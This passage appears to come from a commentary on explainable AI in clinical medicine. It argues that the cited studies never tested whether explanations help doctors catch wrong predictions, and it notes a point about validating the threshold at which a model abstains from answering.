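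None of the experiments described here measured whether an explanation helped clinicians make better decisions. Barbosa and colleagues cite a Chinese hospital where language models improved the accuracy of Alzheimer's diagnosis by 6% and shortened assessments by 37 minutes, but those figures are for using the models, not for explaining their predictions. A direct test would show doctors the same predictions, some of them wrong, with and without explanations, and count the errors they caught in each case. Zhu and colleagues say that people need to validate the threshold at which a model should decline to answer, since it would be useless if it answered "unknown" too often and unsafe if it did so too rarely.
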